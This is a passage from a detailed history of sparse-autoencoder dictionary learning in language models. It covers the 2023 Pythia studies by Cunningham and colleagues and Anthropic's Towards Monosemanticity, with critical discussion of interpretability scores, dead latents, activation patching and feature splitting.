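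Smith wrote that he was posting quickly because the results were so strong, and that he still had to compare them with baselines. He also argued that knowing exactly what each latent responds to mattered less than having a decomposition that reconstructs the activations accurately and lets people specify traits such as honesty. But the toy experiments had shown that a dictionary can reconstruct activations well without being interpretable, so researchers still had to measure interpretability.

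### Scoring explanations automatically

Two minutes per latent is too slow for thousands of latents and several rival methods, and a person who hopes that the method works is not an ideal judge. OpenAI had published an alternative on 9 May 2023. Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, used GPT-4 both to explain neurons and to test the explanations. The procedure has three steps:

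1. GPT-4 reads five passages of 64 tokens on which the neuron is most active, along with the activation on each token, and writes a short explanation.
2. A language model that has only the explanation reads other passages and predicts the neuron's activation on each token.
3. The score is the correlation between the predicted and the actual activations.

If aᵢ is the actual activation on token i, sᵢ the predicted one, and bars mark averages, then

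score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[Σ(aᵢ − ā)² · Σ(sᵢ − s̄)²]

A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall exactly with the activations, whatever scale they use, and 0 means that they are unrelated. The test passages can be all random, or half random and half chosen for high activation. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) explains that including high-activation passages makes the score less noisy but biases it towards strong activations.

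Cunningham adapted this in *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* (2023). He took one 64-token fragment from each of 50,000 web texts and found the 20 with the highest average activation for each latent. GPT-4 wrote an explanation from five of these. GPT-3.5, a cheaper model, then predicted activations on five other high-activation fragments and five random ones. The main score, top-and-random, pooled the tokens from all ten. He also scored the high-activation and random fragments separately.

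A mediocre score can come from a poor explanation of a coherent latent. GPT-4 explained one latent as "the dollar sign symbol, which represents amounts in financial data", and it scored 0.38. But in a line of prices, the latent's activation was 5.5 on "£", 3.7 on "€", 4.9 on "$" and zero on the other eleven tokens. If a simulator followed the explanation exactly and predicted activity only on "$", the correlation on this line would be 0.55. If the explanation had been "currency symbols" and the simulator had predicted equal activity on all three, the correlation would have been 0.98. Cunningham also thought that a broader explanation would have scored better.

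A score of 0.38 was not low by the standards of the time. According to *Neuropsychology and Explainability of AI* (2024), which reused the data of Bills and colleagues, the average score for GPT-2 XL's neurons was about 0.15. When OpenAI announced the method, it reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons scored at least 0.8, and described most of those as not very interesting.

A good correlation on ten fragments is also a fairly weak standard. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023) proposed a stricter one, under which an explanation is right only if the neuron is active on every text that refers to the concept and on no others.

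### The comparison on MLP activations

Cunningham compared the latents with four alternatives. The model's own neurons and random directions involved no learning from the activations. The other two were older methods of data analysis. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions in order of how much the data varies along them, and independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are as statistically independent as possible. In their standard forms, neither can find more directions than there are dimensions, so neither can give a full list of features if superposition is real. But if they had scored as well as sparse autoencoders, there would have been little evidence that the sparsity penalty was useful.

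On one MLP layer of Pythia-70M, the latents had a higher average top-and-random score than the neurons or the random directions. PCA and ICA did no better than the neurons. PCA had an advantage because Cunningham scored the first 40 to 150 directions of each dictionary, and PCA puts its most important directions first. About 30 of those early directions were highly interpretable, but the later ones were no better than neurons. ICA was at a disadvantage because it learned from about 65,000 activations, compared with a million for PCA, so its poor result is weaker evidence about the method.

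Cunningham thought his comparison might be unfair. Each latent's bias and ReLU set a threshold that removes weak activity. The neurons and random directions had no such threshold, and might have seemed just as interpretable with one. He therefore tested the latents without their bias and, separately, the random directions and neurons with a similar bias added. On the top-and-random score, the latents still outperformed the baselines without their bias, and adding a bias did not noticeably improve the random directions.

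The results on random fragments were less clear. Latents without a bias were "essentially useless" for predicting activations there, and adding a bias to the neurons and random directions perhaps helped slightly. So on ordinary text the latents depended on their threshold as well as their direction. Cunningham suggested that the threshold has two opposing effects. It removes noise within a fragment, which makes the activations easier to predict. But he had used only random fragments with some activity, and the threshold makes those more likely to be about the same thing as the top fragments. The two kinds are then harder to tell apart, which lowers the combined score.

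The result came from the only dictionary he had tested on MLP activations. It was evidence that sparse autoencoders find better directions than the neurons. But because the dictionary had 2,048 latents for 2,048 neurons, the result did not test whether sparse autoencoders find more features than the layer has dimensions, as superposition predicts.

### Why the combined score failed on the residual stream

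In the residual stream, the latents' average top-and-random score was no higher than that of the stream's own coordinates. Cunningham had expected the method to work better there, because the residual stream more closely resembles the setting of *Toy Models of Superposition*. The coordinates also scored clearly higher than random directions, which was odd because the choice of coordinates is arbitrary in theory.

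The latents beat every baseline on both the high fragments and the random ones when he scored the two sets separately. They lost their lead only when he pooled the sets.

This can happen because the pooled correlation depends on differences between fragments as well as differences within them. Some coordinates of the residual stream stay high through a whole fragment, for instance one made up largely of numbers. GPT-4 explains such a coordinate as "numeric values, sequences, and lists". From this explanation, one can predict that the coordinate will be high throughout a fragment of numbers and low elsewhere, but not which tokens within the fragment have the highest values. Choosing the top fragments by their average activation makes the problem worse, because it selects those where a coordinate is high throughout.

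A made-up case with one top fragment and one random fragment, each of three tokens, shows how the ranking can reverse:

| | Actual activations (top; random) | Predictions (top; random) | Top only | Random only | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate | 9, 10, 11; 0, 1, 2 | 9, 10, 9; 0, 1, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.98 |
| Latent | 0, 8, 4; 0, 4, 2 | 0, 8, 0; 0, 8, 0 | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.77 |

The coordinate's pooled score is almost perfect because the top fragment is higher overall, even though the predictions are unrelated to the activations within either fragment. The latent has a lower pooled score despite good predictions within both fragments.

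The problem also affects neurons, where a high pooled score may only mean that the explanation identifies the right kind of text. *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (2026) later found this in OpenAI's data, where an idealised predictor that worked only at the level of whole passages scored higher than GPT-4. Whether this matters depends on the question. A direction that tracks the topic of a passage may be a real feature, and Cunningham thought these coordinates deserved study. But someone who wants to know how a model processes a sentence token by token needs the scores within fragments.

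However, he chose between the scores after seeing the results. Top-and-random was OpenAI's main measure, and he called its null result "ultimately misleading" once his method had done better on the other two. His explanation is convincing, and he published all three scores. The later paper by Cunningham and colleagues kept top-and-random as its main measure, on which the latents scored higher in the earlier layers, though their advantage shrank towards the end of the model.

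In the residual stream, latents that appeared almost identically in several dictionaries did better than the rest, even on the pooled score. This might be because the other latents needed more training. But the explanations of the best-matched latents included "instances of the indefinite article 'a'" and the word "as" in comparisons, and Cunningham suggested that dictionaries may agree most on simple, very common features. If so, choosing latents by agreement, as Smith had done, makes a whole dictionary look more interpretable than it is.

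## The paper of September 2023 and its acceptance at ICLR 2024

The July comparison covered one MLP layer and one residual stream layer of Pythia-70M, and it tested only how well a language model could predict when a latent is active. Two months later, the same group had scored latents in all six layers of the residual stream. They had also begun to test what latents do by removing single latents from Pythia-70M and editing sets of them in the larger Pythia-410M.

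Cunningham and colleagues posted this work as a preprint on 15 September 2023 and revised it on 19 September and 4 October. They showed it as a poster at ATTRIB, a NeurIPS workshop on tracing models' behaviour to its causes, and then at ICLR in 2024. The preprint and workshop versions list the authors as Cunningham, Ewart, Smith, Huben and Sharkey, while the ICLR proceedings list them as Huben, Cunningham, Smith, Ewart and Sharkey. The preprint's note on contributions doesn't explain the new order, since it marks Cunningham, Ewart and Smith as equal contributors but not Huben, who had uploaded the preprint. Smith appears as "Logan Riggs" on the preprint and "Logan Smith" in the proceedings.

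### Training the dictionaries

Unlike the December autoencoders, those of Cunningham and colleagues shared weights between the encoder and decoder. Tying the weights halves the memory needed and removes the choice between interpreting the encoder direction and the decoder direction. It did not worsen the autoencoders for the residual stream, but it did worsen some of those for MLP layers.

For the main comparison they used two latents per dimension, or 1,024 latents for a residual stream of 512 dimensions. They trained on activations from the Pile, a large collection of text. A run on 5 to 50 million activations took less than an hour on a single GPU, far less compute than training the language model had taken. Sharkey and colleagues had worried in December that training the autoencoder might take more compute than training the language model, but they were imagining hundreds of latents per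 dimension, so these runs only partly address that worry.

To choose the penalty coefficient α, Cunningham and colleagues looked at how many latents stayed alive, meaning active more than 10 times in 10 million activations. On the residual stream, with a suitable α, dictionaries could have at least four latents per dimension before any died. The group did not estimate the number of features per dimension, but applying the December 2022 rule to this result would suggest at least four. The earlier estimate, for a different model, was at least 390.

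The paper's MLP results give a good reason not to infer the number of features from the number of dead latents. Many latents died even when α was zero, with no penalty to switch off spare ones. An MLP layer's nonlinearity leaves much of the activation space empty, and a latent can get stuck where almost no input reaches it. A count of live latents can therefore be too low because a bad starting position kills useful ones, or too high because undertraining keeps spare ones alive.

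The dead latents also limited what the group could conclude about MLP layers. In some dictionaries with twice as many latents as neurons, fewer than half the latents were active enough to score, leaving fewer usable latents than neurons. The early layers were better, and untying the weights kept more latents alive in every layer. But the method could not reliably find more directions than an MLP layer has neurons, as one would want if superposition is real. For this reason the paper is mostly about the residual stream, even though the clearest success in July had been on an MLP layer.

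### Interpretability in six layers

Cunningham and colleagues used the scoring procedure from July, and the main score again mixed strongly activating fragments with random ones. They scored 150 directions from each method in each layer and compared the latents with the residual stream's coordinates, random directions, PCA and ICA.

In the early layers the latents scored far higher than all four alternatives, but the advantage shrank with depth. In layer 4, the second to last, ICA did about as well, and in the last layer the latents were barely better than the alternatives. The group suggested that sparse autoencoders may work less well late in a model. They also suggested that the scoring might be at fault, because late features may be more complex and easier to explain by what they make the model predict than by the text that activates them. GPT-4 was given only the text, and it was known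 to have trouble with patterns that depend on the previous or next token. Both suggestions are reasonable, but no experiment in the paper rules out the simpler possibility that the late latents are less interpretable.

Averages hide how modest individual scores were. The group printed the first five latents from layer 1 in the dictionary's arbitrary order, so nobody had picked them for being clear:

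| GPT-4's explanation, shortened | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter W and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly personal names and some nouns | 0.57 |
| Legal terms and court cases | 0.19 |

The mean score is about 0.31. The negative score means that GPT-3.5's predictions had a slight tendency to be high where the latent was low. GPT-4 described the highest-scoring latent as responding to a digit and also to people's names, which is close to the definition of polysemantic. A latent that responds to two unrelated things can still be easy to predict if the explanation lists both. So the scores support the claim that latents are more predictable than other directions, but they are weaker evidence for the abstract's further claim that latents are more monosemantic.

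Cunningham and colleagues checked two ways the comparison might have been unfair. One was the mixture of fragments. When they scored only random fragments, all the scores fell considerably, but the latents still did better than the baselines, most clearly in the early layers.

Cunningham had also worried in July that the latents outperformed PCA and ICA directions because of their thresholds. For the September paper, the group tested this by letting only the K strongest PCA or ICA directions be active at a time, with K equal to the average number of active latents in a comparable dictionary. This reduced the latents' lead only slightly, if at all.

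The September results for the residual stream still conflict with those from July. *Autointerpretation finds sparse coding beats alternatives* had reported that, under the mixed score, latents had no advantage and the coordinates scored above random directions. In September, under the same score, latents beat the alternatives and the coordinates were no better than random directions. Cunningham's explanation for July, that the mixed score favours coordinates that stay high through a whole fragment, should still have applied. The later comparison covered more layers and used newly trained dictionaries, but the group did not explain the reversal.

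ICA also did better than in July. The group now fitted it to about four million activations of the residual stream, still fewer than most of the autoencoders had, and it was the best of the alternatives. The group reasoned that if many features overlap with a direction, their interference adds up to something close to a bell curve. A direction that matches one rare feature should be near zero most of the time and occasionally very large. ICA looks for directions whose values depart from a bell curve, so it may find some that match a single feature. To test this, the group correlated the interpretability scores with kurtosis, a measure of how heavy a distribution's tails are. The correlation was positive but weak, and they reported it as 0.24 in the text and 0.15 in the table.

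Dictionaries from half to eight times the width of the residual stream had similar average interpretability scores. Because a dictionary with fewer latents than dimensions scored about as well as the larger ones, these scores are not evidence of superposition. The argument for larger dictionaries was that they reconstructed the activations more accurately while each latent remained about as interpretable.

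### Apostrophes and closing parentheses

The case studies also examined effects on the model's output, which the scores did not measure. One latent was active almost only on apostrophes, though at low activations it also responded to other punctuation. When Cunningham and colleagues removed it from the residual stream, the prediction of "s" fell most, which makes sense because "s" often follows an apostrophe, as in "let's" or a possessive. The removal lowered the scores of about 12,000 tokens in all, though the plot leaves out changes smaller than 0.1. Smith's LaTeX latent from the summer had no effect as easy to explain.

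The latent responded to only some apostrophes. Separate latents responded to those in words like "I'll", in "don't" and "won't", and in names like O'Brien. It is hard to say whether this describes the model well. The model has to predict different letters in each case, so separate latents could be useful to it. But a person might have expected a single feature for apostrophes, and the loss does not measure whether the autoencoder divides them as finely as the model does.

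The group found the latent by feeding the model a short text ending in an apostrophe after "Dave" and checking which latents were most active there. The strongest mainly reflected a single, unusually large coordinate of the residual stream. The second was the O'Brien latent, and the third was the one in the case study. The group also looked for the coordinate that best represented apostrophes. Its highest values were often on apostrophes, but its middle and lower values were on many other tokens. This shows that the dictionary contains a cleaner apostrophe detector than the coordinates do, but the group chose this latent deliberately, so figures for typical latents have to come from the scores.

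The other case study traced a latent in the last layer of Pythia-70M back through the model. Multiplying the latent's direction by the model's output weights showed that it favoured different forms of the closing parenthesis. To find out what activated it, the group sampled 20 contexts where its activation was at least half its maximum. They then removed each latent of the previous layer in turn, reran the model, and ranked those latents by how much the target latent's activation fell. Repeating the procedure for the highest-ranked latents gave a tree going back through the layers. Its branches included latents for dates, acronyms and phrases inside parentheses, which seem to correspond to different reasons for closing a parenthesis.

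Some links in the tree show only that information was carried forward, not how the model computed anything. The residual stream carries most of its contents from layer to layer, so a direction in one layer often has a near copy in the next, and the group noted that many of the connected latents pointed in similar directions. Removing latents one at a time can also miss a cause if another latent takes over from it. The group had tried to find connections directly from the weights, by passing a layer 4 direction through the MLP and looking for a match in layer 5, but reported finding nothing meaningful.

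### Changing Bob to Vanessa

For a test that involved a whole behaviour, Cunningham and colleagues turned to indirect object identification, a task that Wang and colleagues had studied in GPT-2 in 2022. A typical prompt is "Alice and Bob went to the store. Alice gave a snack to", which a good model continues with "Bob". If one replaces Bob with Vanessa in the first sentence, the answer becomes "Vanessa". The experiment asked how few latents one has to change in the Bob prompt to make the model answer as if it had read the Vanessa prompt. It went as follows:

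1. Run Pythia-410M on the Vanessa prompt. Record the output probabilities and, at one layer of the residual stream, the latents' activations c̄.
2. Run it on the Bob prompt as far as the same layer, which gives an activation x and latents c.
3. Choose a set F of latents and move only those to their Vanessa values:

x′ = x + Σ_{j∈F} (c̄ⱼ − cⱼ) fⱼ

4. Let the model continue from x′ and compare its output with the output for the Vanessa prompt.

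Suppose one latent stands for Bob and has the value 4 in the Bob prompt and 0 in the other, while a latent for Vanessa has the values 0 and 5, respectively. Patching these two adds 5 times the Vanessa direction to x and subtracts 4 times the Bob direction. The rest of x stays the same, including whatever the autoencoder fails to represent.

The measure of success was the KL divergence, Σ p ln(p/q), where p and q are each token's probabilities in the two outputs. It is zero if the outputs are identical. If Vanessa has 90% and Bob 10% in one output, and the reverse in the other, it is about 1.76.

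The group needed a way to choose F, because a dictionary has far too many subsets to try each one. They adapted ACDC, an algorithm that Conmy and colleagues had published earlier in 2023 for finding the parts of a model that matter for a task. ACDC tries removing components one at a time and leaves out those whose removal changes the output by less than a threshold. Running it on latents at different thresholds gives a rough order of importance, and F can be the first latent in that order, the first two, and so on. The search is greedy, so a better set of the same size may exist.

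They compared sparse dictionaries with PCA and with a dictionary trained at α = 0, which has the same form but no sparsity penalty. The sparse dictionaries needed fewer patched directions and smaller changes to the activation than PCA to bring the output equally close to the Vanessa output. The dictionary trained without the penalty had no such advantage over PCA, which is good evidence that sparsity was responsible. The main result came from a layer near the middle of the model's 24, and the group ran the same test at six depths.

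A stronger penalty meant that fewer latents were needed, but it also raised the lowest divergence that patching could reach. The formula explains why. Write x_B and x_V for the true activations on the two prompts, and e_B and e_V for the parts that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct. If one patches every latent, the result is

x′ = x_V + e_B − e_V

so the edited activation still contains the error from the Bob prompt in place of the one from the Vanessa prompt. The outputs match only if those errors don't matter. With all of its components, PCA reconstructs every activation exactly, so it has no such remainder and can reach zero. Sparse dictionaries were therefore better for a small edit and worse for a complete one.

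The errors also made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. When the group replaced the layer 2 activations of Pythia-70M with the autoencoder's reconstructions, the model's perplexity on the Pile rose from 25 to 40. This is roughly the difference between choosing each token from 25 equally likely ones and choosing from 40, and it corresponds to an increase of 0.47 in the loss. The reconstructions were therefore missing some information that the model uses.

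The group wrote in the abstract that they could locate the causes of this behaviour "to a finer degree than previous decompositions". The earlier decomposition they had tested was PCA, which is fairly easy to beat here because its leading directions reflect variation over all text, and there is no reason for the difference between two names to lie along a few of them. The group did not patch a direction computed from the names themselves, or ICA directions, though ICA had been the strongest baseline for interpretability. They also counted the latents that ACDC selected without interpreting them, so the experiment does not show that the model's answer depended on latents with readable meanings such as "Bob". Later researchers returned to the same task with features they had worked out beforehand, which is a harder test.

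### What changed between the posts and the paper

The causal experiments were the main addition. To judge a dictionary, the group now checked some effects on the output as well as whether a language model could find plausible descriptions for the dictionary's latents. They also broadened the interpretability comparison to cover every layer of the residual stream and used a better-trained ICA baseline.

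Cunningham and colleagues had dropped the toy data and any estimate of the total number of features. More importantly, they no longer used agreement between dictionaries to test whether a dictionary was right. Cunningham had already suspected in July that dictionaries agree mostly on simple, common features. The paper gave another reason to doubt that test. As α increased, reconstruction steadily worsened and fewer latents were active, with no bend in the curve to mark a best setting. Sharkey and colleagues had hoped for such a bend in December. Cunningham and colleagues took the lack of one as some evidence that activations have no single correct sparse decomposition, though they said that many more experiments would be needed to confirm this. If they are right, two dictionaries can differ without either being wrong, and a model may have no single correct list of features.

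This is hard to reconcile with the paper's more ambitious statements. In July, Cunningham had described his results as "additional evidence" that networks use distributed representations. In September, the group wrote in the abstract that the work "indicates that it is possible to resolve superposition in language models". They had also announced the paper on LessWrong with "Directions" where the title now has "Features". The body of the paper is more careful, with qualifications that are mostly missing from the title and abstract. There, the group distinguished between the dictionary's features, which they had learned, and the network's features, which they assumed to exist and hoped to match. They also said that their dictionaries did not capture all the information in a layer and that the method did not yet work well on MLP layers.

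The paper received a good deal of criticism before conference referees decided on it. The group thanked Conmy, whose algorithm they had adapted, and the OpenAI team behind the interpretability score for discussing the design of experiments. On LessWrong, a reader objected that the paper had no section on related work and mostly cited other safety researchers, and listed several papers on training networks to be sparse. Cunningham replied that he had seen almost none of them, which suggested "a big hole in my knowledge", and promised to add more background. The October preprint has a related work section that cites three of the papers on the reader's list. A group member also said on the forum that they were rewriting the fourth section to focus on editing activations, and that section became the experiment with names.

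The workshop abstract includes the claim about interpretability but not this experiment. The ICLR abstract includes the experiment and matches the abstract of the October preprint word for word. Judging by these texts, the largest change to the paper's claims came before the conference's decision, and the sentence about resolving superposition stayed the same after acceptance. The group did not update the preprint after 4 October 2023, so that version shows the paper as it stood before acceptance.

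## Anthropic's parallel study of October 2023

On 4 October 2023, the day Cunningham and colleagues last revised their preprint, Anthropic published *Towards Monosemanticity* on its Transformer Circuits Thread. Bricken and colleagues trained the same kind of autoencoder on an MLP layer, where the Pythia study had the most difficulty. They used a far smaller language model and hundreds of times more activations, and examined a few latents in much greater detail.

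### Why a sparse autoencoder

By then Anthropic had tried all three strategies against superposition that *Toy Models of Superposition* had listed. It had expected that a model trained without superposition would perform worse but would at least be easy to interpret. To test this, Brian Chen, a member of the team, trained models in which usually only one neuron was active at a time. The neurons were still polysemantic, even though a layer that activates one neuron at a time can't have superposition, because it never combines neurons to represent something.

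The one-neuron example from the start of this history explains why. The neuron helps predict four equally common tokens. Cross-entropy, the loss that language models train on, is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one of them and about 0.7 if it fires for two. It is lower when the neuron narrows down the answer a little every time than when it identifies one token with certainty but doesn't distinguish the other three. Squared error averages ½ either way. A neuron that fires for one token is exactly right a quarter of the time and otherwise spreads its prediction over three tokens, for a squared error of 2/3. A neuron that fires for two always divides its prediction between two tokens, for a squared error of ½.

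Autoencoders train on squared error, so Bricken and colleagues could hope to find monosemantic units after training the language model, even though that training had not produced them. They claim more generally that language models will usually prefer polysemantic neurons, however sparse the neurons are. They support this claim with this example and a set of experiments that they describe without figures.

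The remaining option was dictionary learning on a finished model. Finding the sparsest description of an activation is NP-hard, so no known algorithm does it quickly in every case. Classical methods approximate the answer with a separate search for each input. Anthropic tried several of these methods and had trouble with overfitting. It settled on the weaker autoencoder because it can handle huge amounts of data and resembles the model's own layers.

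Aidan Ewart, who co-wrote the Pythia paper, later gave another reason in a forum discussion. He said Anthropic had found that dictionaries from FISTA, a classical algorithm, worked less well than sparse autoencoders, although they reconstructed activations more accurately at the same sparsity. If so, a method can do better than an autoencoder on the quantities the autoencoder is trained to optimize and still produce a less useful dictionary.

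### The model, the data and dead latents

The language model had one layer, with a residual stream of 128 dimensions and 512 MLP neurons. In *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), Robert Huben, who co-wrote the Pythia paper, estimated that Anthropic's model had only about 200,000 parameters outside the tables that turn tokens into vectors and back, compared with 19 million for Pythia-70M and 300 million for Pythia-410M. The dictionary that Anthropic studied most closely had 4,096 latents and about 4.2 million weights, roughly 20 times the model's parameter count outside those tables.

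Anthropic chose such a small model partly because it probably has fewer features to find. A single layer also makes it easy to see what a latent does, because the logit lens that Smith had used on Pythia then gives approximately how much the latent raises or lowers the score of every possible next token. These amounts are the latent's logit weights. The drawback is that a model with such a direct path to the output is more likely to have features that are directions. Bricken and colleagues acknowledged that their results might not carry over to deeper models, and cited the work on Pythia as evidence that they would.

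Anthropic's researchers collected activations for 250 tokens from each of 40 million passages and shuffled the activations. Each autoencoder trained on about 8 billion of them, without repeating any. The dictionaries ranged from 512 latents, one per neuron, to 131,072, or 256 per neuron.

| | Cunningham and colleagues | Bricken and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Pythia-70M (6 layers) and Pythia-410M (24 layers) | Purpose-built transformer with 1 layer |
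| Site | Mostly the residual stream | MLP activations |
| Encoder and decoder weights | Tied | Separate |
| Training tokens | 5 to 50 million | 8 billion |
| Explainer model | GPT-4, with GPT-3.5 predicting activations | Claude 2 for both steps |

The teams also treated dead latents differently. The Pythia group left them dead, while Anthropic revived them by resampling. It did this four times in the first tenth of training, as follows:

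1. Find every latent that has not been active in the last 12,500 training steps, or about 100 million activations.
2. Measure the autoencoder's loss on 819,200 inputs, and draw one input for each dead latent with probability proportional to the square of that loss. An input with three times the loss of another is nine times as likely to be drawn.
3. Point the latent's decoder direction at the chosen input.
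4. Point its encoder weights the same way, but make them only a fifth as long as those of the average live latent, and set its bias to zero.

The dead latents therefore restart on inputs that the dictionary handles badly. Their short encoder weights keep them weakly active at first, so they don't disrupt the latents that already work.

Of the 4,096 latents in the main dictionary, 168 were dead at the end of training and another 292 were active on fewer than one token in a million. The other 3,636 amount to about seven per neuron. This was a clear advance, because Cunningham and colleagues could not reliably get more live latents than neurons in an MLP layer. It is unclear how much of the improvement came from resampling, because Anthropic also used separate encoder and decoder weights, more data and a simpler model, and did not publish systematic tests of each change. Anthropic did find that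 resampling worked better than leaving dead latents alone, but most latents in very wide dictionaries still ended up almost never active.

### The Arabic-script latent

Checking what a latent responds to requires an independent way to tell whether that thing is present. Bricken and colleagues therefore picked four latents whose subjects a program can recognise from the characters alone: Arabic script, Hebrew script, DNA sequences and base64 (a way of writing binary data as letters and digits). They acknowledged choosing these latents because they were easy to analyse.

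For Arabic script, the program computes a score for each string s:

log [P(s | Arabic) / P(s)]

The score is positive if the string is more likely in Arabic script than in text overall. By Bayes' rule, the ratio inside the logarithm equals P(Arabic | s) / P(Arabic). Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the training tokens, so for a string written entirely in it, the ratio is about 1/0.0013, or 770.

Of the tokens that activate the latent, 81% are Arabic. The share is 98% for activations above 5 but only 25% for the weakest activations. Even 25% is almost 200 times the rate of Arabic in the data, but it means that most of the weakest activations are on non-Arabic tokens. One possible reason is that the latent's direction is slightly off, so it also responds slightly to neighbouring features.

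The latent also misses some Arabic text. It does not activate on the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article, but a different latent does. When the tokenizer splits one Arabic character into two tokens, this latent usually activates only on the second. Over 40 million tokens, its activation has a correlation of 0.74 with the program's score, which reflects both the misses and the false positives.

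The effects on the model's output are stronger evidence, because the autoencoder isn't trained on that output. When the team removed the Arabic script latent from the activations, the model became worse at predicting Arabic tokens and better only at punctuation that other scripts share. This suggests that the latent reflects something the model uses, not just a pattern in the text. The team also held the latent at its highest observed value while giving the model the numbers from 1 to 10, which it would normally continue by counting. The model wrote Arabic script instead.

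No single neuron responds to Arabic script the way the latent does. Anthropic looked at the 20 strongest examples for every neuron in the model and found Arabic script in only one example, from a neuron whose other examples were 18 in English and one in Cyrillic. The latent's direction has sizeable weights on 27 neurons, and the three largest weights are negative. The neuron whose activity most resembles the latent's responds to a mixture of foreign languages, of which Arabic is a small part. Someone examining the model one neuron at a time would almost certainly have missed that it represents Arabic script.

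Finally, the team trained a second transformer from a different random start and learned a dictionary for it. One latent in this dictionary had activations that correlated at 0.91 with those of the first latent. Both latents strongly raise the scores of Arabic tokens, but the correlation between their logit weights was only 0.23 because they differ on the many thousands of other tokens, where the weights are small and look like interference from other features.

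The results for the other three latents were similar but less clear-cut. Their matches in the second model had correlations of 0.85 to 0.92. The correlation with the program's score was 0.8 for DNA, 0.55 for Hebrew and only 0.38 for base64. Bricken and colleagues mostly attribute the low base64 figure to the program, because it also counts hexadecimal numbers, which have their own latent.

### How interpretable the typical latent is

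For typical latents, the team relied most on human judgement. Adam Jermyn, one of the authors, rated 162 latents and neurons without being told which were which. He scored each one out of 14 for his confidence in an interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted both the activations and the logit weights. He rated 412 samples from the whole range of activations, whereas Smith in July had mostly looked at strong ones. The median score was 12 for latents and 0 for neurons, where 0 meant that he could not form a hypothesis.

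This is a very large difference, and it is more convincing than an automated score because Jermyn also had to make sense of weak activations. But it is one person's judgement, and Jermyn had worked on the method. Jermyn may also have been able to tell neurons from latents with the labels hidden, because neurons are active on far more tokens.

To evaluate larger numbers of latents and neurons, the team adapted OpenAI's method. Claude 2 read 49 examples for each latent or neuron, wrote an explanation, and used it to predict activations on 60 new snippets of nine tokens each. Half of the new snippets came from across the range of activation, whereas the Pythia group had combined the most strongly activating snippets with random ones. Claude predicted the activations of latents much better than those of neurons. In another test, it used the explanation to judge whether a latent or neuron makes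 a given token more likely. It was right 74% of the time for latents and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

The activation scores are hard to interpret because the test contained far more active tokens than ordinary text does. In the appendix, the team reweighted the examples to correct for this, and many latents' scores fell almost to zero, while the neurons' scores changed less. The latents' scores fell so far because latents are rarely active. If a latent is active on one token in 10,000 and its explanation wrongly predicts activity on 1% of the rest, there are about 100 false positives for every real activation. An explanation can therefore be good enough to recognise a latent's examples but useless for predicting when the latent will be active in ordinary text.

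The team also ran a control that the Pythia study did not have. They shuffled the entries of each of the transformer's weight matrices, which destroys what the model has learned, and trained a dictionary on the scrambled model's activations. The median score for predicting activations was higher for this dictionary than for the one trained on the original model. Many of the scrambled model's latents responded to a single token, such as "file", which made them very easy to explain. Among latents that responded to more than one token, those from the original model scored higher, while those from the scrambled model scored about as well as neurons.

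So a high activation score does not show that a latent reflects anything the model has learned. Both 2023 studies used such scores to argue that sparse autoencoders work. The tests that involved the output did distinguish the real model from the scrambled one. Claude's guesses about likely next tokens were no better than chance for the scrambled model, and Jermyn's ratings, which took logit weights into account, were higher for the real one.

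### Loss recovered, and no overall measure

Interpretable latents are of limited use if they leave out most of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues measured this by replacing the MLP activations with the autoencoder's reconstruction and seeing how much worse the model predicted text:

loss recovered = (L₀ − L̂) / (L₀ − L)

Here L is the model's normal loss, L̂ the loss with the reconstruction, and L₀ the loss with all the MLP activations set to zero. The main dictionary recovered 79%, meaning that using its reconstruction raised the loss 21% as much as zeroing the activations did. The largest dictionary, with the same sparsity penalty but 32 times as many latents, recovered 94.5%.

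The team considered these percentages overestimates, because a model with a zeroed layer is an especially bad point of comparison. They could get similarly high figures by training a transformer from scratch with a small MLP layer. The last few per cent may also be the hardest to explain, if they depend on many rare features. The percentages can't be compared with the Pythia study's result, which was a rise in perplexity at a different site in a different model.

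The team had looked for a single measure of dictionary quality, like test loss in most machine learning, but had "yet to find anything satisfactory", and in discussing future work they described themselves as to some extent "wandering in the dark". They first proposed that the best dictionary would minimise the total information needed to describe both the dictionary and the data. On real activations, this measure favoured some dictionaries with hundreds of latents active at once over sparser ones, and it did not generally agree with how interpretable the latents seemed. They instead relied on reading latents by hand, counting how many were alive and how often they were active, checking the reconstruction error, and testing changes on toy data.

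Sharkey and colleagues had also faced the problem of how to tell whether a dictionary was right, and in December 2022 they proposed three signs that it was. Ten months later, Anthropic had a far larger budget but no better signs to replace them. It had many separate checks, most of which agreed.

### Feature splitting

One of the December signs relied on the assumption that correct dictionaries of different sizes should find the same directions. Anthropic found that larger dictionaries instead use several latents to represent what smaller ones represent with one, and called this feature splitting. The 512-latent dictionary had one latent for base64, the 4,096-latent dictionary had three, and the 16,384-latent dictionary had many more.

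The three base64 latents looked redundant until the team examined them. One mostly responds to letters and another to digits. These two predict nearly the same tokens, except that the digit latent gives much lower scores to further digits. This makes sense because the tokenizer would have merged two adjacent digits into one token, so a single digit is followed by something else. The third latent responds to base64 that encodes ordinary text. The team worked this out from the token "ICAgICAg", which decodes to six spaces. They had not thought to look for this distinction in a model with 512 neurons.

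Splitting may also explain the single-word latents that Smith had found in Pythia's residual stream. Such latents are puzzling in an MLP layer, because a model can learn which token usually follows another without one. In a small dictionary, Anthropic found a latent that was active on every word whose first token was just "P". Larger dictionaries had several latents in its place, each for "P" in a different context and with different effects on the output, which the small dictionary had apparently merged.

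But it is unclear where the splitting should stop. One of the larger dictionaries had over a hundred latents that mainly respond to "the" in particular contexts, such as mathematical writing. The model might have one feature for "the" and another for mathematics, which the L1 penalty merges because the penalty is smaller for one active latent than for two. This is the same failure as in the toy case of two features that always occur together. Bricken and colleagues accepted that this might be part of the explanation, but thought that the model does represent some of the combinations. If it had only the two separate features, it could only add their effects, raising the scores of all words that follow "the" and of all mathematical words. A feature for "the" in mathematical writing can specifically favour "denominator" and "theorem".

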